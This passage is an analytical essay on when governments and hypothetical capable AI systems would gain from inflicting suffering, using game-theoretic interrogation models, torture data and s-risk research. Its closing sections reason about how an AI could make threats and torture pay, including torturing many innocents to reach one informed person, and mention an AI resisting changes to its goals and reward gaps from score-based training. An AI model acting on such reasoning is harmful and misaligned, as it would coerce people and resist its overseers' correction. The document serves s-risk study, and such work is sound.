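# When a Capable Agent Would Have Instrumental Reasons to Inflict Suffering

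## What counts as an instrumental reason to inflict suffering

An agent has an instrumental reason to inflict suffering when the suffering would bring about something else that the agent wants. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, which can include a person, a government or an AI system. For example, a kidnapper threatens a hostage so that the family will pay, and a secret police force tortures a prisoner to get names. Political scientists have studied such reasons for decades, mostly in governments. More recently, researchers who worry about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have asked whether a capable AI system could have them too, even if nobody built it to be cruel.

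Suppose a government is fighting rebels who hold a town, and it closes the only road in. Medicine stops arriving and people fall ill. In one version, the government closed the road to keep weapons out; it knows about the sick and doesn't care. In another, weapons never came by that road, and the government closed it because it expects sick townspeople to beg the rebels to surrender. In a third, the rebels surrendered last month, the road has no military use, and the president keeps it closed because he wants the townspeople to suffer for siding with the rebels.

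The government that wants to stop weapons is indifferent to the suffering it causes, which is a side effect that gains it nothing. The government that wants a surrender has an instrumental reason to inflict suffering. The president is a sadist, if sadism means wanting others to suffer for its own sake, at least under some conditions. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) uses nearly this definition, which is broader than the everyday one because it doesn't require enjoyment. It therefore includes someone who thinks an enemy deserves to suffer and finds it fair when he does.

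The definition is also narrower than everyday usage, since many acts that look sadistic have other motives. Buhler gives the example of bullfighting, where spectators may just enjoy an impressive performance and lack empathy for the bull. Psychologists' questionnaires have the same problem. One scale for sadistic impulses includes the statement "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", but a person who agrees with it has, on the face of it, reported an instrumental reason. The clearest evidence of real sadism comes from criminals who torture strangers in secret, knowing they will soon kill them, because it is hard to see what other motive they could have.

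Spite is a separate motive, the desire to frustrate another agent's preferences for its own sake, whether or not anyone suffers. If the president secretly burns the town's founding charter, which the townspeople treasure and will never learn they have lost, he has acted from spite without making anyone suffer. Buhler's companion post, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, says that the sadist cares about what the victim experiences, while the spiteful agent cares about whether the victim gets what he wants. The two motives can mix, as when someone eats meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy the upset. A sadist without spite would be happy to hurt a person who consents, would ignore a chatbot he believed to have preferences but no feelings, and would want to see the suffering for himself. Buhler's practical reason for separating the two is that a little spite may be useful, because an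 agent that hits back is harder to bully, whereas it's difficult to say the same for sadism.

### Sorting the cases

We can sort most cases by asking whether the agent would lose anything if the victim felt nothing. Suppose the townspeople had a hidden store of medicine and felt well. A blockade against weapons would work just as before, but a blockade meant to force a surrender would become pointless, and so would the president's. To tell those last two apart, we can ask whether the agent would still want the suffering once it had everything it hoped to get by it. When the rebels give up, the government that wanted a surrender reopens the road, but the president keeps it closed.

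This test misses spite. The president loses nothing if the townspeople feel nothing about the charter, yet he is far from indifferent to them. Where spite is possible, one has to consider the victim's preferences as well as their feelings.

Motives also change over time and differ between people at the same event. Buhler suggests that the human wish for revenge evolved because punishing those who wronged you was beneficial, and cites research in which people playing economic games took revenge on partners they knew they would never meet again. Revenge that began as a useful deterrent seems to have become an end in itself for the person taking it. The test depends on what the agent wants now. Public torture in medieval Europe is harder to classify. Buhler calls it retributive and tribal sadism, which may well describe the crowd, but a ruler who staged the event could have wanted obedience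 and felt little about the victim.

A threat can also work entirely through what somebody else believes. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns the public about criminals who take photos from social media, alter them to look like pictures of a hostage, and demand a ransom from the family. The criminals hold nobody, and they lose nothing if the supposed victim feels nothing, as long as the family doesn't find out. The more careful question is therefore whether the agent would lose anything if the victim felt nothing *and everyone whose behaviour mattered knew it*. When a threat depends only on belief, pretending to hurt someone can replace hurting them, although the family's terror is still real. How far pretence can go depends on how well the target can check, which matters a good deal for threats between AI systems.

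### When suffering pays

An agent can have an instrumental reason to do something without having sufficient reason to do it. According to Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), scholars from the 1950s through the 1970s tended to treat state violence as a pathology, something that leaders of poor or autocratic countries were more or less compelled to do. Later models treat repression as a decision. They predict it when leaders judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, that their other ways of keeping control look bad, and that coercion is likely to succeed.

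That gives a basic condition. A calculating agent chooses suffering only if

*expected gain from inflicting it − cost of inflicting it > expected gain from the best painless alternative − cost of that alternative.*

A painless alternative is the cheapest way to reach the same goal without anyone suffering, such as payment, surveillance or persuasion. To put invented numbers on it, say a surrender is worth 100 to the government. The blockade has a 50% chance of producing one and costs 20 in soldiers, money and reputation, for a net value of 30. An offer of amnesty has only a 40% chance but costs 5, for a net value of 35. The government should offer the amnesty, even though the blockade is more likely to work and more than pays for itself. Arguments about whether torture "works" often stop at the left-hand side of the inequality, and the left-hand side can't settle the matter. (Doing nothing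 is painless too, and nets zero, so infliction has to beat that as well.)

The condition assumes an agent that is indifferent to the suffering itself. Scruples would add a drawback to the left-hand side, and sadism would add a benefit. The condition also assumes that the agent makes this calculation, which real governments often seem not to do. *The Death and Life of State Repression* describes repression as "sticky", slow-moving and mostly non-adaptive, with ruling groups continuing it until a disruptive event makes them stop. So the inequality can show when inflicting suffering would benefit an agent, but it is a poor way to predict what a particular police force will do next year.

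To apply the condition to a real or imagined case, one has to fill in its terms. Six questions do this.

1. **What does the agent need?** This fixes the size of the gain, and also what kind of thing would count as success. A police force that needs a signed confession doesn't need the confession to be true. One that needs the location of a hideout does.
2. **What painless alternative exists?** If the rebels would take an amnesty, the case for the blockade may collapse. If they would rather die, it may not.
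3. **Can the agent verify the results?** An interrogator who can't check an answer may be paying for a lie.
4. **Can the agent commit to stopping?** A prisoner who expects the pain to go on whatever he says has little reason to say anything useful. This is one case of a commitment problem, the inability to make a threat or promise believable because breaking it later will be tempting.
5. **What does infliction cost the agent?** Guards and buildings cost money, and people who might have cooperated stop doing so.
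6. **Who would see it, and could they penalise it?** Being seen is not enough. *The Death and Life of State Repression* finds no support for the idea that naming and shaming, international law, economic sanctions or military intervention stop repression. Democratisation did help, perhaps because it hands the power to penalise to people inside the country.

### Torture in law and in the data

International law defines torture partly by its purpose. Article 1 of the *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, applies when someone intentionally inflicts severe physical or mental pain or suffering on a person for "such purposes as" getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for any reason based on discrimination. The definition applies only if a public official, or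 someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts the pain, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces to it. It excludes pain that comes only from lawful sanctions.

Most of the purposes on that list are instrumental. The list includes pressure on third persons, so a policeman who hurts a man to make the man's brother talk has committed torture. The phrase "such purposes as" leaves room for other, similar purposes. It is unclear whether this wording covers a guard who hurts a prisoner purely for his own satisfaction. It does not cover a private kidnapper and would not cover an AI system acting on its own account, so "inflicting suffering" is the safer phrase for the AI cases.

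Governments rarely admit to torture, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence of when it happens. Much of the research comparing countries uses coded allegations. Coders read the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department and give each country a score for each year. *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) documents one such dataset, which covers 1976 to 2024 and includes torture in a general measure of state violence. More torture comes to light in open societies, so a country can score worse partly because its lawyers and journalists are freer. Davenport points out that human rights reports record what the state did but not what its opponents were doing, which researchers need to know to tell whether the violence was a response to a threat. For that information they use newspapers, which tend to omit events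 that are small or drawn out, or that happen on days when space is short.

Surveys of prisoners give more direct evidence from victims. In *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020) used a 2016 survey by Mexico's national statistics agency of a representative sample of 58,127 prisoners, which included questions about specific abuses by police and prosecutors around the time of arrest. They distinguished beatings, which 66% of prisoners reported, from what they call institutionalised torture, which 54% reported. This second category covers abuse that requires a dedicated space, equipment or training and therefore, they argue, some support from the institution. An overlapping 65% reported threats of false charges or of harm to their families. People accused of theft reported institutionalised torture slightly more often than people accused of homicide, which doesn't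 fit the popular view of torture as a last resort against terrorists.

The figure depends on the definition. The World Justice Project, a rule-of-law organisation, looked at 51,658 prisoners from the same survey who had been arrested between 2006 and 2016 and estimated that 79% had suffered torture or ill-treatment. Both figures cover only people who ended up in pretrial detention or with a prison sentence, so they omit anyone the police tortured and released, and anyone who died. But if torture produces confessions and confessions produce convictions, we would expect victims to be overrepresented in prison, which would bias the figures upward.

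Archives are the remaining source, and the best one for some questions, because an institution that tortured people and kept minutes may have recorded what it asked, what it heard and what it did next, which coded scores and prisoners' memories don't provide. But the clerks worked for the torturers, and records get lost. Most trial records from the Spanish Inquisition's first phase, from 1480 to the 1530s, are gone, according to Ereticopedia, a reference work on heretics and inquisitors. Historians estimate the numbers largely from accounts of autos da fe, the public ceremonies that announced sentences, and for some tribunals even those accounts are fragmentary or missing.

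All of these methods count suffering that happened, so they miss threats that succeed without being carried out. A country with little recorded torture might be humane, or its people might obey because they know they would be tortured if they didn't.

### Suffering on a larger scale

The AI side of the subject comes largely from research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed so far. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires the suffering to exceed the current total by several orders of magnitude, so it excludes factory farming, which kills about 70 billion land animals a year. The usual worry is a future with vast numbers of digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer.

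Baumann divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal causes suffering that nobody intended. Agential s-risks come from agents who intend harm. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, such as wild animals suffering on many planets.

Instrumental suffering doesn't fit into a single category of this scheme. Baumann classes suffering that is useful for gaining information, such as experiments on sentient creatures or simulations of minds that can suffer, as an incidental s-risk, and threats to bring about terrible outcomes in order to make an opponent yield as an agential one. Within both categories, cases differ in whether the agent would lose anything without the suffering. A laboratory testing whether a chemical is poisonous would lose nothing if its animals felt no pain, but a laboratory testing a painkiller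 could not run its experiment. Similarly, when an AI system simulates people to predict what they will do, their suffering is useful to it only if models that feel nothing would predict less accurately.

It is very unclear how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, but adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that most intelligent agents would have reasons to shape the future around something other than suffering. Even so, instrumental reasons are worth studying because an AI system with quite an ordinary goal could still find that suffering helps to achieve it.

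### Regimes as a stand-in for AI systems

Governments have a long historical record of deciding whether to inflict suffering on a large scale, while AI systems have none. Governments are also fairly similar to the kind of agent in question. Most of them want things other than suffering, and they hold great power over people who can't easily leave and have tools other than torture. If torture turned out to be useless to them even under those circumstances, that would be some reassurance about AI. If it helped them achieve their goals under particular conditions, the next question would be whether an AI system might meet the same conditions.

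The human record applies least well to AI systems where it depends on specifically human traits. A human prisoner has one body, which tires and can die, and this limits what an interrogator can do. An AI system's opponent may be another AI system that feels nothing. Trying to hurt it would then achieve nothing, and any pressure would have to go through other beings whose fate it cares about. Or the victim may be a digital mind that does feel, in which case whoever holds it could make copies and would no longer be limited to a single body.

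An AI system might also differ from human torturers in lacking fear. Torturers often act out of fear, seeing the prisoner as a deadly threat, and usually don't get what they wanted. Without fear distorting its judgement, an AI system could avoid a lot of useless cruelty, but it could also notice more quickly when cruelty would be useful. It might still share a ruler's interest in staying in control. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an AI with goals of its own would have strong incentives to stop anyone from changing them.

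Career incentives can also give someone an instrumental reason to inflict suffering. In interviews, police officers told Magaloni and Rodriguez about bonuses for the number of arrests or for "solved murders per month", which reward an officer for a confession whether or not it is true. Torture can therefore earn an officer money without helping the government. Developers train AI systems on scores, which leaves room for a similar gap between what is rewarded and what anyone wanted.

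The need for staff may be the largest difference between states and AI systems, and its effect on the use of violence is the hardest to predict. *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence* notes that states repress through agents, who need pay and equipment. Agents can also refuse, talk to journalists or change sides. An AI system that can copy itself might need none of them, which would remove an expense and several potential witnesses. But staff can also push a ruler towards violence. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy* describes research on 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006, which found that autocrats cracked down harshly on protests partly to keep the support of their military leaders, and that the military sometimes went further than its orders. An AI system without generals would not need to use violence to keep their support.

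## Testing whether suffering would yield information

The best-known argument for torture is that a prisoner knows something important and will reveal it to stop the pain. The argument assumes that the torturer has the right person and can recognise a true answer, and that the prisoner believes talking, and only talking, will end the pain. Economists and political scientists have worked out that when some of these conditions are missing, a torturer can usually expect to gain much less than the argument suggests.

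### A model of interrogation

*Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models interrogation as a game between a torturer and a suspect. It assumes that the torturer wants only information, not to terrify people or produce a false confession, and can check every answer. Only a suspect who knows where a bomb is can give a useful address. These assumptions favor torture, so poor intelligence work can't explain the limits on torture that follow from the model.

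The suspect has information with probability μ. If he does, it is worth x to the torturer, the suspect loses x by revealing all of it, and he can reveal it piece by piece. Each period of torture lowers the suspect's utility by Δ and the torturer's by c, which reflects moral revulsion, the risk of prosecution, and the loss of interrogators and cells that could be used for someone else. A suspect who reveals information worth z and is tortured for τ periods ends up with −z − Δτ, and the torturer ends up with z − cτ.

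Suppose the torturer can bind itself completely to a plan. It demands information worth y and commits to τ periods of torture if it doesn't get it. An informed suspect talks if talking costs him no more than the torture would, that is, if y ≤ Δτ, so a threat of y/Δ periods is just enough. With probability μ the suspect is informed and talks. With probability 1 − μ he has nothing to say, and the torturer has to carry out the threat. Its expected payoff is

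*μy − (1 − μ)c(y/Δ) = y[μ − (1 − μ)c/Δ].*

If μΔ is at least (1 − μ)c, the torturer's best strategy is to demand everything the suspect might know, or as much as time allows. Otherwise, the best strategy is to make no demands and not use torture.

Suppose the information is worth 100, Δ = 1, c = 0.5, and the suspect is as likely to be informed as not. The torturer threatens 100 periods of torture. Half the time it gains 100, and half the time it loses 50 torturing someone who knows nothing, for an average gain of 25.

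In this version, informed suspects talk at once, so the torturer hurts only ignorant ones. Whom the police arrest therefore matters a great deal. *Tortured Logic* (Schiemann 2017) cites the political scientist Darius Rejali's estimate that, on the most charitable reading, French forces in the Battle of Algiers arrested fifteen innocent people for every insurgent. Even if every insurgent knew something useful, μ would be only 1/16. A perfectly committed torturer would then break even only if its own disutility from torture were at most a fifteenth of the victim's.

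### Why an informed suspect might stay silent

Real torturers can change their minds, and suspects know this. In Baliga and Ely's main model, the torturer can commit only to the current period, which creates two problems.

One problem is that the threat to keep torturing a suspect until he talks may not be credible. Each time he stays silent, it becomes more likely that he knows nothing, and torturing someone who knows nothing has only downsides. At some point the torturer will want to give up and move on to somebody else. An informed suspect who expects this may decide to hold out until then.

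The torturer also has trouble making a credible promise to stop. A suspect who makes a small admission proves that he is informed, which gives the torturer reason to press for the rest. Baliga and Ely call this a ratchet effect. It means that an open-ended interrogation can have an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side wants to depart) in which torture has no value, however much the suspect knows. The suspect refuses every demand because a first admission would only bring more demands, and the torturer expects him to refuse and so never starts.

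People who gave practical advice about interrogation seem to have noticed the same incentives. An al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote warned members that giving up a little information would only intensify the torture. A CIA manual advised interrogators to ease the pressure after a confession and to present the relief as a reward that would last as long as the prisoner cooperated.

*How Torture Fails* (Einolf 2022) examines the testimony of 57 people whom Saddam Hussein's government tortured in Iraq. Most said they had resisted and given no information. They knew the courts relied on confessions to convict, and they expected that talking would lead to more torture. But of the 31 who said they really had worked against the government, 12 said they had given accurate information about that work. Some survivors may have been reluctant to admit that they talked, so the true share could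 be higher.

### The ceiling on credible torture

If a torturer has j periods left, an informed suspect who talks now will give up information worth at most jΔ, since he could instead refuse and suffer for j periods, losing Δ in each. If he stays silent, the torturer loses c for the current period. The torturer therefore breaks even, and can credibly continue, only if the chance of a confession in this period is at least c/(jΔ + c).

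These chances have to add up. Ignorant suspects never confess, so the interrogation reaches any given period with a probability of at least 1 − μ. And the total probability of a confession can't exceed μ, the probability that there is anything to confess. Baliga and Ely's Theorem 2 follows. The torturer tortures for at most K periods, where K is the largest whole number for which

*(1 − μ) × [c/(Δ + c) + c/(2Δ + c) + … + c/(KΔ + c)] ≤ μ.*

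The ceiling given by this formula does not depend on x, the value of the information, so it is the same whether a suspect might know about one bomb or fifty. This is a problem for the usual defence of torture, which relies on enormous stakes. High stakes make the torturer want the information more, but they make an informed suspect equally keen to keep it, and his incentive to talk is the amount of pain he expects to avoid.

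At even odds, the terms in the brackets must add up to no more than 1. If c = 0.5Δ, they are 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. The first six add up to about 0.96 and the seventh pushes the total above 1, so K = 6. A lower c makes each term smaller, and because successive terms shrink slowly, the ceiling rises sharply. The table uses μ = 0.5, information worth 100 and Δ = 1. The gains without commitment come from the period-by-period bounds in Baliga and Ely's proof. These gains don't include discounting, which would lower them.

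| Torturer's cost per period | Ceiling K | Expected gain with full commitment | Most it can gain without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 40 | about 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 14,417 | 45 | about 17 |

K is a loose upper bound. With c = 0.5Δ it allows six periods, but the period-by-period bounds require the torturer to be at least 47% sure that its suspect has information to start a two-period interrogation, and 54% sure to start a three-period one. At even odds, the torturer can therefore sustain at most two periods, and it does best with one. The equilibrium in which torture achieves nothing still exists, so the outcome could be anywhere between zero and the ceiling.

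The ceiling is also measured in periods, where a period is the time for which the torturer can commit itself. Baliga and Ely show that K stays the same when periods get shorter. With K = 6, a torturer who decides once a day whether to continue can credibly threaten at most six days of torture, and one who decides every hour can threaten at most six hours. Even 14,417 periods last only ten days if the torturer reconsiders every minute, or four hours if it reconsiders every second. The value of torture approaches zero as the time between decisions approaches zero.

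But the cost column matters most for judging an unfamiliar agent. In the model, the torturer stops because it minds wasting effort on someone who knows nothing. Cutting this cost from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the most it can gain without commitment from 0.25 to about 17, and at zero cost the formula sets no limit on K. The finding that torture is nearly worthless therefore assumes a fairly high cost to the torturer, and does not apply to an agent that can inflict suffering at almost no cost.

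In Baliga and Ely's model, a known deadline makes torture less effective, even though defenders of torture often appeal to a ticking bomb. A suspect who starts talking early will have to keep giving up information until the deadline, so he doesn't start, and nearly all effective torture has to wait until there is little time left to extract anything. If the information can't be split up, as when half the combination for defusing a bomb is useless, the torturer would have to demand all of it in the last period. A suspect who values it at more than one period of pain would refuse. By backward induction, torture then achieves nothing in any earlier period either.

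### Payment, harsher techniques and a torturer who enjoys the work

Baliga and Ely also consider paying for information. A buyer who can't be trusted to pay later can still trade small sums for small pieces, because each exchange is complete in itself. An ignorant suspect has nothing to sell, so the buyer pays nothing if it has the wrong person. If the information is worth more to the buyer than to the suspect, these small trades reach the best possible outcome for the buyer, however short the periods are. This works only if the buyer can't use torture. If it can, the first sale reveals that the suspect is informed, and the buyer then prefers threats, which require neither payment nor torture as long as he gives in. A suspect who foresees this won't sell. A government that wants to buy information can therefore benefit from a law that stops it from torturing the seller.

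Access to harsher techniques can backfire for a similar reason. Suppose the torturer would do best with a mild technique over two periods. An informed suspect expects to lose Δ in each period whether he talks or not, so he may as well talk. Suppose the torturer can also use a harsher technique, which inflicts a loss of Δ′. If the suspect talks in the first period, he reveals that he is informed, and the torturer switches to the harsher threat to extract more. The suspect would then lose Δ + Δ′ by talking, but only 2Δ by staying silent. He therefore stays silent, and the torturer ends up worse off than without the harsher option.

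An employer might try to avoid giving up too early by hiring a torturer who enjoys the work. If he enjoys it slightly, he will keep hurting a silent suspect even when he is certain the suspect knows nothing, so the threat is credible and informed suspects talk. They reveal their information slowly, however, because they need to hold some back to get him to stop. He also tortures people whenever there is no information to extract, and if he enjoys it enough, he never asks for any. The employer would like to dismiss him once a suspect seems ignorant, but if it can do that, informed suspects can again hope to outlast him by staying silent. A sadist may therefore be useful to an agent that isn't sadistic, but only within narrow limits and only while nobody can stop him.

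### When the torturer can't recognise the truth

All of this assumes that the torturer can check the answers. In *Epistemic Systems*, Koppl (2005) argues that torture is effective only if the investigators can recognise the truth when they hear it and can credibly commit to stopping once they have it. If they can't tell a true address from a false one, telling the truth reduces the pain no more reliably than a plausible lie, and the prisoner loses less by lying. Koppl criticises an earlier model by Wantchekon and Healy for taking both conditions for granted.

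Rejali describes a woman in Chile who broke down after several days of torture and named the nuns and priests who had sheltered her. Her interrogators were devout and conservative and couldn't believe it, so they went on torturing her. He also cites a French torturer in Algeria who recalled prisoners talking freely about dead militants and abandoned hiding places, which may all have been true but was nearly useless.

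The conditions sometimes hold. Koppl discusses a kidnapper in Germany who had collected a ransom and repeatedly lied to the police about where the boy was. When they threatened him with torture, he told them where to find the boy, who was already dead. The police were sure they had the right man, could check the place he named, and had no reason to continue once they had found the boy. Koppl thinks such cases are unusual, because most prisoners with political secrets belong to a group that can move its people and weapons as soon as a member disappears.

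Questioning two prisoners separately may also help. If they haven't agreed on a story, their answers will match only when both tell the truth, so the investigator can wait until they do. This works until their organisation learns to prepare a cover story, and the investigator still has to persuade both prisoners that the pain will stop. Koppl concludes that "torture works best when it is needed the least", which seems right for interrogators who must already know a lot to judge what they hear.

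Schiemann models several of these uncertainties in one game. The detainee may have information and be willing to give it up under threat, may have it and never give it up, or may be innocent. The interrogator doesn't know which, and can't be sure that a detainee who talks has told everything. The detainee doesn't know whether the interrogator is pragmatic or a sadist who will continue regardless. Schiemann finds eight possible outcomes, depending on what each side believes and whether the questions are leading. The interrogator gets all the information in only two of them, and a detainee is tortured in seven.

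Schiemann treats two out of eight possible outcomes as a sign of unreliability and compares torture with a car that starts half the time. This part of the argument is weak, because a list of possible outcomes doesn't show how often each one happens. He also draws the beliefs as a cube and estimates that the combinations leading to full information without needless torture of a cooperative detainee fill less than a quarter of it. That fraction is a probability only if every combination is equally likely, and there is no particular reason to think so.

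His logical argument is much stronger. A detainee who has information will reveal it only if he expects to be punished for silence, but the interrogator can't tell his silence from an innocent person's. The threat therefore works only if she is willing to torture innocent people too. Defenders of torture who promise to reserve it for the guilty can't keep that promise and still have an effective threat.

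When an interrogator loses little by torturing, she does better in Baliga and Ely's model, but the best outcome becomes less likely in Schiemann's. The two results are compatible because they concern different detainees. An interrogator with little to lose can more credibly threaten to keep hurting someone who stays silent, but she is also less likely to stop hurting someone who has told her everything, in case he knows more. A detainee who understands this has less reason to start talking. An agent that loses little by inflicting suffering would therefore still need some way to show that it will stop once someone has told it everything.

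False answers can also be worse than no answer. Baliga and Ely value them at zero, but an investigator who believes one may act on it. They cite Lawrence Wilkerson, a former chief of staff at the US State Department, who said that evidence of contacts between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda came from the torture of a prisoner named al-Libi. There had been no contacts, and al-Libi had described them to make the torture stop. In Einolf's Iraqi testimony, innocent people made things up, and some guilty people gave accurate information, then inaccurate information when the torture continued. An interrogator who couldn't check their answers could not have known when the accurate information stopped.

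### What the Inquisition's records show

Nobody can run a proper experiment on whether torture works. Bloche's *Toward a Science of Torture?* argues that a rigorous comparison with other kinds of interrogation is impossible and would be plainly unethical, which leaves both sides trading anecdotes. Schiemann and Pérez-Sales (2018), in *Torturing Without a Parachute*, reply that he underrates the other scientific evidence. They have a point, since we know many things without a controlled trial. But none of the evidence below lets us find out what the same prisoners would have said without torture.

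The political scientist Ron Hassner looked for better evidence in the archives of the Spanish Inquisition, which had centuries of practice. *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post, describes the results of his article *The Cost of Torture*. A manuscript from the Toledo tribunal records 1,046 cases between 1575 and 1610. The court tortured 123 of these suspects, and 29% of them (about 36 people) confessed. Each confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to convict.

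The inquisitors collected testimony for months or years and kept suspects in prison without telling them the charges. When they used torture, they generally asked no questions and only instructed the suspect to tell the truth. They wanted confirmation of what other witnesses had said, and thought new information from torture would be unreliable. In Mexico City in 1596, Pedro Rodríguez Saz insisted that the witnesses against him had lied. Under torture he then described a secret Jewish fast at a friend's house, named six people who had been there, and said he couldn't remember about a seventh. *Corroborative Torture* (Hassner, 2022) examines eleven such cases from the second wave of the Mexican trials and classifies them all as corroborative.

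This comes close to what Koppl's conditions require. Because the suspect hadn't seen the file, a match between his story and the file was informative, much as a match between the stories of two separated prisoners would be. It wasn't proof, because someone whose friends had all disappeared into the same prison could guess fairly well what the court wanted to hear, and some of the testimony in the file came from other frightened people.

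The 29% is also hard to interpret. Of the Toledo suspects whom the court did not torture, 42% confessed, but the court used torture mostly on suspects who had already held out, so the difference doesn't show that torture made people less likely to confess. The 29% doesn't show how much torture added either, since some of the 36 might have confessed anyway after another year in a cell.

Historians disagree about how careful the inquisitors were. Before Hassner's article appeared, Soyer (2017) used inquisitorial trials in Spain and Portugal to argue that torture is counterproductive, because the judges presumed guilt and asked leading questions. If that was common practice, the confessions would have matched the files even if they were false, and the match would no longer be the best evidence that they were accurate. The disagreement is partly about which trials to look at, and an answer for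 Toledo wouldn't settle it for every tribunal.

Even on Hassner's reading, the Inquisition archives offer little support for using torture to find a bomb. On the website *Intelligence and Interrogation*, Hassner writes that torture has sometimes forced people to reveal true and crucial information, but that it is slow and tends to yield fragments even under the best conditions. The inquisitors needed prisons, clerks and years of patience, and they mostly got information they had already heard, so an organisation with similar resources and information may have little need for torture.

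### The CIA programme

The best-documented modern case is the CIA's detention and interrogation programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which ran between 2002 and 2009. Feinstein (2014) told the Senate in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* that the committee spent five and a half years reviewing the programme. Its staff went through about 6.3 million pages of documents, according to the television station KEYT. The committee released a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full study of about 6,700 pages remained classified.

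The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that the CIA's techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or make prisoners cooperate. It also concluded that the interrogations were far more brutal than the agency had told policymakers. Schiemann, using the committee's figures, notes that more than one in five of the 119 known detainees were innocent.

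The CIA disputed many of the findings. TIME reported that the agency released a summary of its response the same day, and that current and former officials credited the programme with much of the information that helped break up al-Qaeda's central leadership. Republicans on the committee took no part in the study, and six of the seven signed a dissent in which they said the programme had saved lives. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the minority also recalled that John Brennan, before he became director of the CIA, had called the study "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief". In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) Report* (2015), the scholar Austin Long, who had no stake in the programme, also judged the committee's critique of the CIA to be flawed.

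The committee and the CIA partly disagree about what counts as working. A prisoner who says something useful after being tortured might have said it anyway, or the CIA might have had it from someone else. The committee can therefore be right that torture wasn't an effective method, even if the CIA is right that prisoners it tortured produced useful intelligence. Hassner attributes the poor results to the amateurs who ran the programme, built up no expertise, and chose prisoners for their guilt rather than for what they were likely to know. If that is right, the programme is weak evidence about what a patient and competent torturer could achieve.

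### What would change for a capable AI

A capable AI system might be that competent torturer. Humans have a poor record of getting information through torture, largely because they can't check answers, can't make binding commitments and face consequences for what they do. An AI system might differ in each of these respects, with some differences making torture more useful to it and others making it less useful.

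A capable agent could probably verify answers much better than a police force can. With access to bank records, messages and satellite images, it could check a prisoner's story against all of them, which would meet the first of Koppl's conditions. But the same access would often let it find the answer without the prisoner, through surveillance or an ordinary search. Torture keeps an advantage only where an answer is easy to check but hard to find, as with a password. However, a password can't be split up, because half of it is useless, and in Baliga and Ely's model torture has no value for such information unless the torturer can commit itself or can make a single period of torture worse for the suspect than giving up the password.

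Commitment would therefore make the largest difference. In the numerical example with c = 0.5, a binding plan raises the torturer's gain from at most 0.25 to 25. Human torturers have no good way to bind themselves. Baliga and Ely point out that a court can't enforce a contract about something that happens in secret, and that a torturer can't build a reputation for keeping his word if nobody sees whether he keeps it. An AI system could avoid both obstacles if it could fix its own future behaviour and let the prisoner verify that it had done so. Without such a device, its speed would be a disadvantage, because a system that can reconsider every millisecond has very short periods.

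A system that felt no revulsion and needed no staff would also have a lower c. If it fully commits to its threats, torture is worthwhile to it when μ, the probability that the suspect knows something, is at least c/(Δ + c). That threshold is 33% at c = 0.5Δ and about 1% at c = 0.01Δ. At the lower threshold, the system could gain by threatening a hundred people, one of whom knew the answer, and then torturing the other ninety-nine.

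The system could instead pay for the information, but in the model a threat can be cheaper. Suppose the suspect would sell the information for y. An offer to buy it costs μy on average, since only an informed suspect can collect. A binding threat costs (1 − μ)c(y/Δ) on average, since only ignorant suspects suffer. The threat is cheaper exactly when μΔ exceeds (1 − μ)c, which is also the condition for torture to be worthwhile under full commitment. An agent that can bind itself, inflicts suffering at low cost and cares about nothing else would therefore choose the threat in most cases. Factors the model leaves out could change its choice, such as retaliation, lost cooperation and any concern for the victims its developers managed to give it.

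If the prisoner is a digital mind, anyone with enough control to make it suffer would probably also have access to the files that store its memories. The system could then look up the answer and would have no reason to torture the prisoner for it. There could be exceptions, because the system might have a copy of the mind but be unable to read it, for instance if a memory is encoded in a way that only the mind itself can use. Questioning several copies separately wouldn't necessarily help, because Koppl's cross-check relies on prisoners inventing different lies, and two copies of the same mind might well invent the same one.

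## Whether better surveillance replaces torture

A common argument is that a capable agent would have little use for cruelty because it would have better ways to get information. Governments offer a rough test of this. Since about 2000, many have acquired tools for reading messages, tracking phones and recognising faces, and political scientists have studied what happened to state violence afterwards.

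*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) sets out two predictions about how surveillance affects violence. If surveillance substitutes for violence, a government that knows more uses less violence, because it can stop opposition before a crowd forms. If the two are complements, better information leads to more violence, because the government knows whom to hurt, and hurting known opponents causes less public anger than hurting people at random.

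Both predictions can come true in the same country, because "less violence" can mean fewer victims, fewer mistaken victims or milder treatment. Suppose a government has 500 active opponents. Without surveillance it hurts 1,000 people, of whom 100 are opponents. With surveillance it hurts 300 people, of whom 240 are opponents. The number of victims falls by 70% and the share who are opponents rises from 10% to 80%, but an opponent's risk of being hurt more than doubles, from 20% to 48%. If the government also treats each victim four times as severely, total suffering rises by a fifth. None of the studies below measures the number of victims, the precision of targeting and the severity of treatment together, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

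### The number of victims

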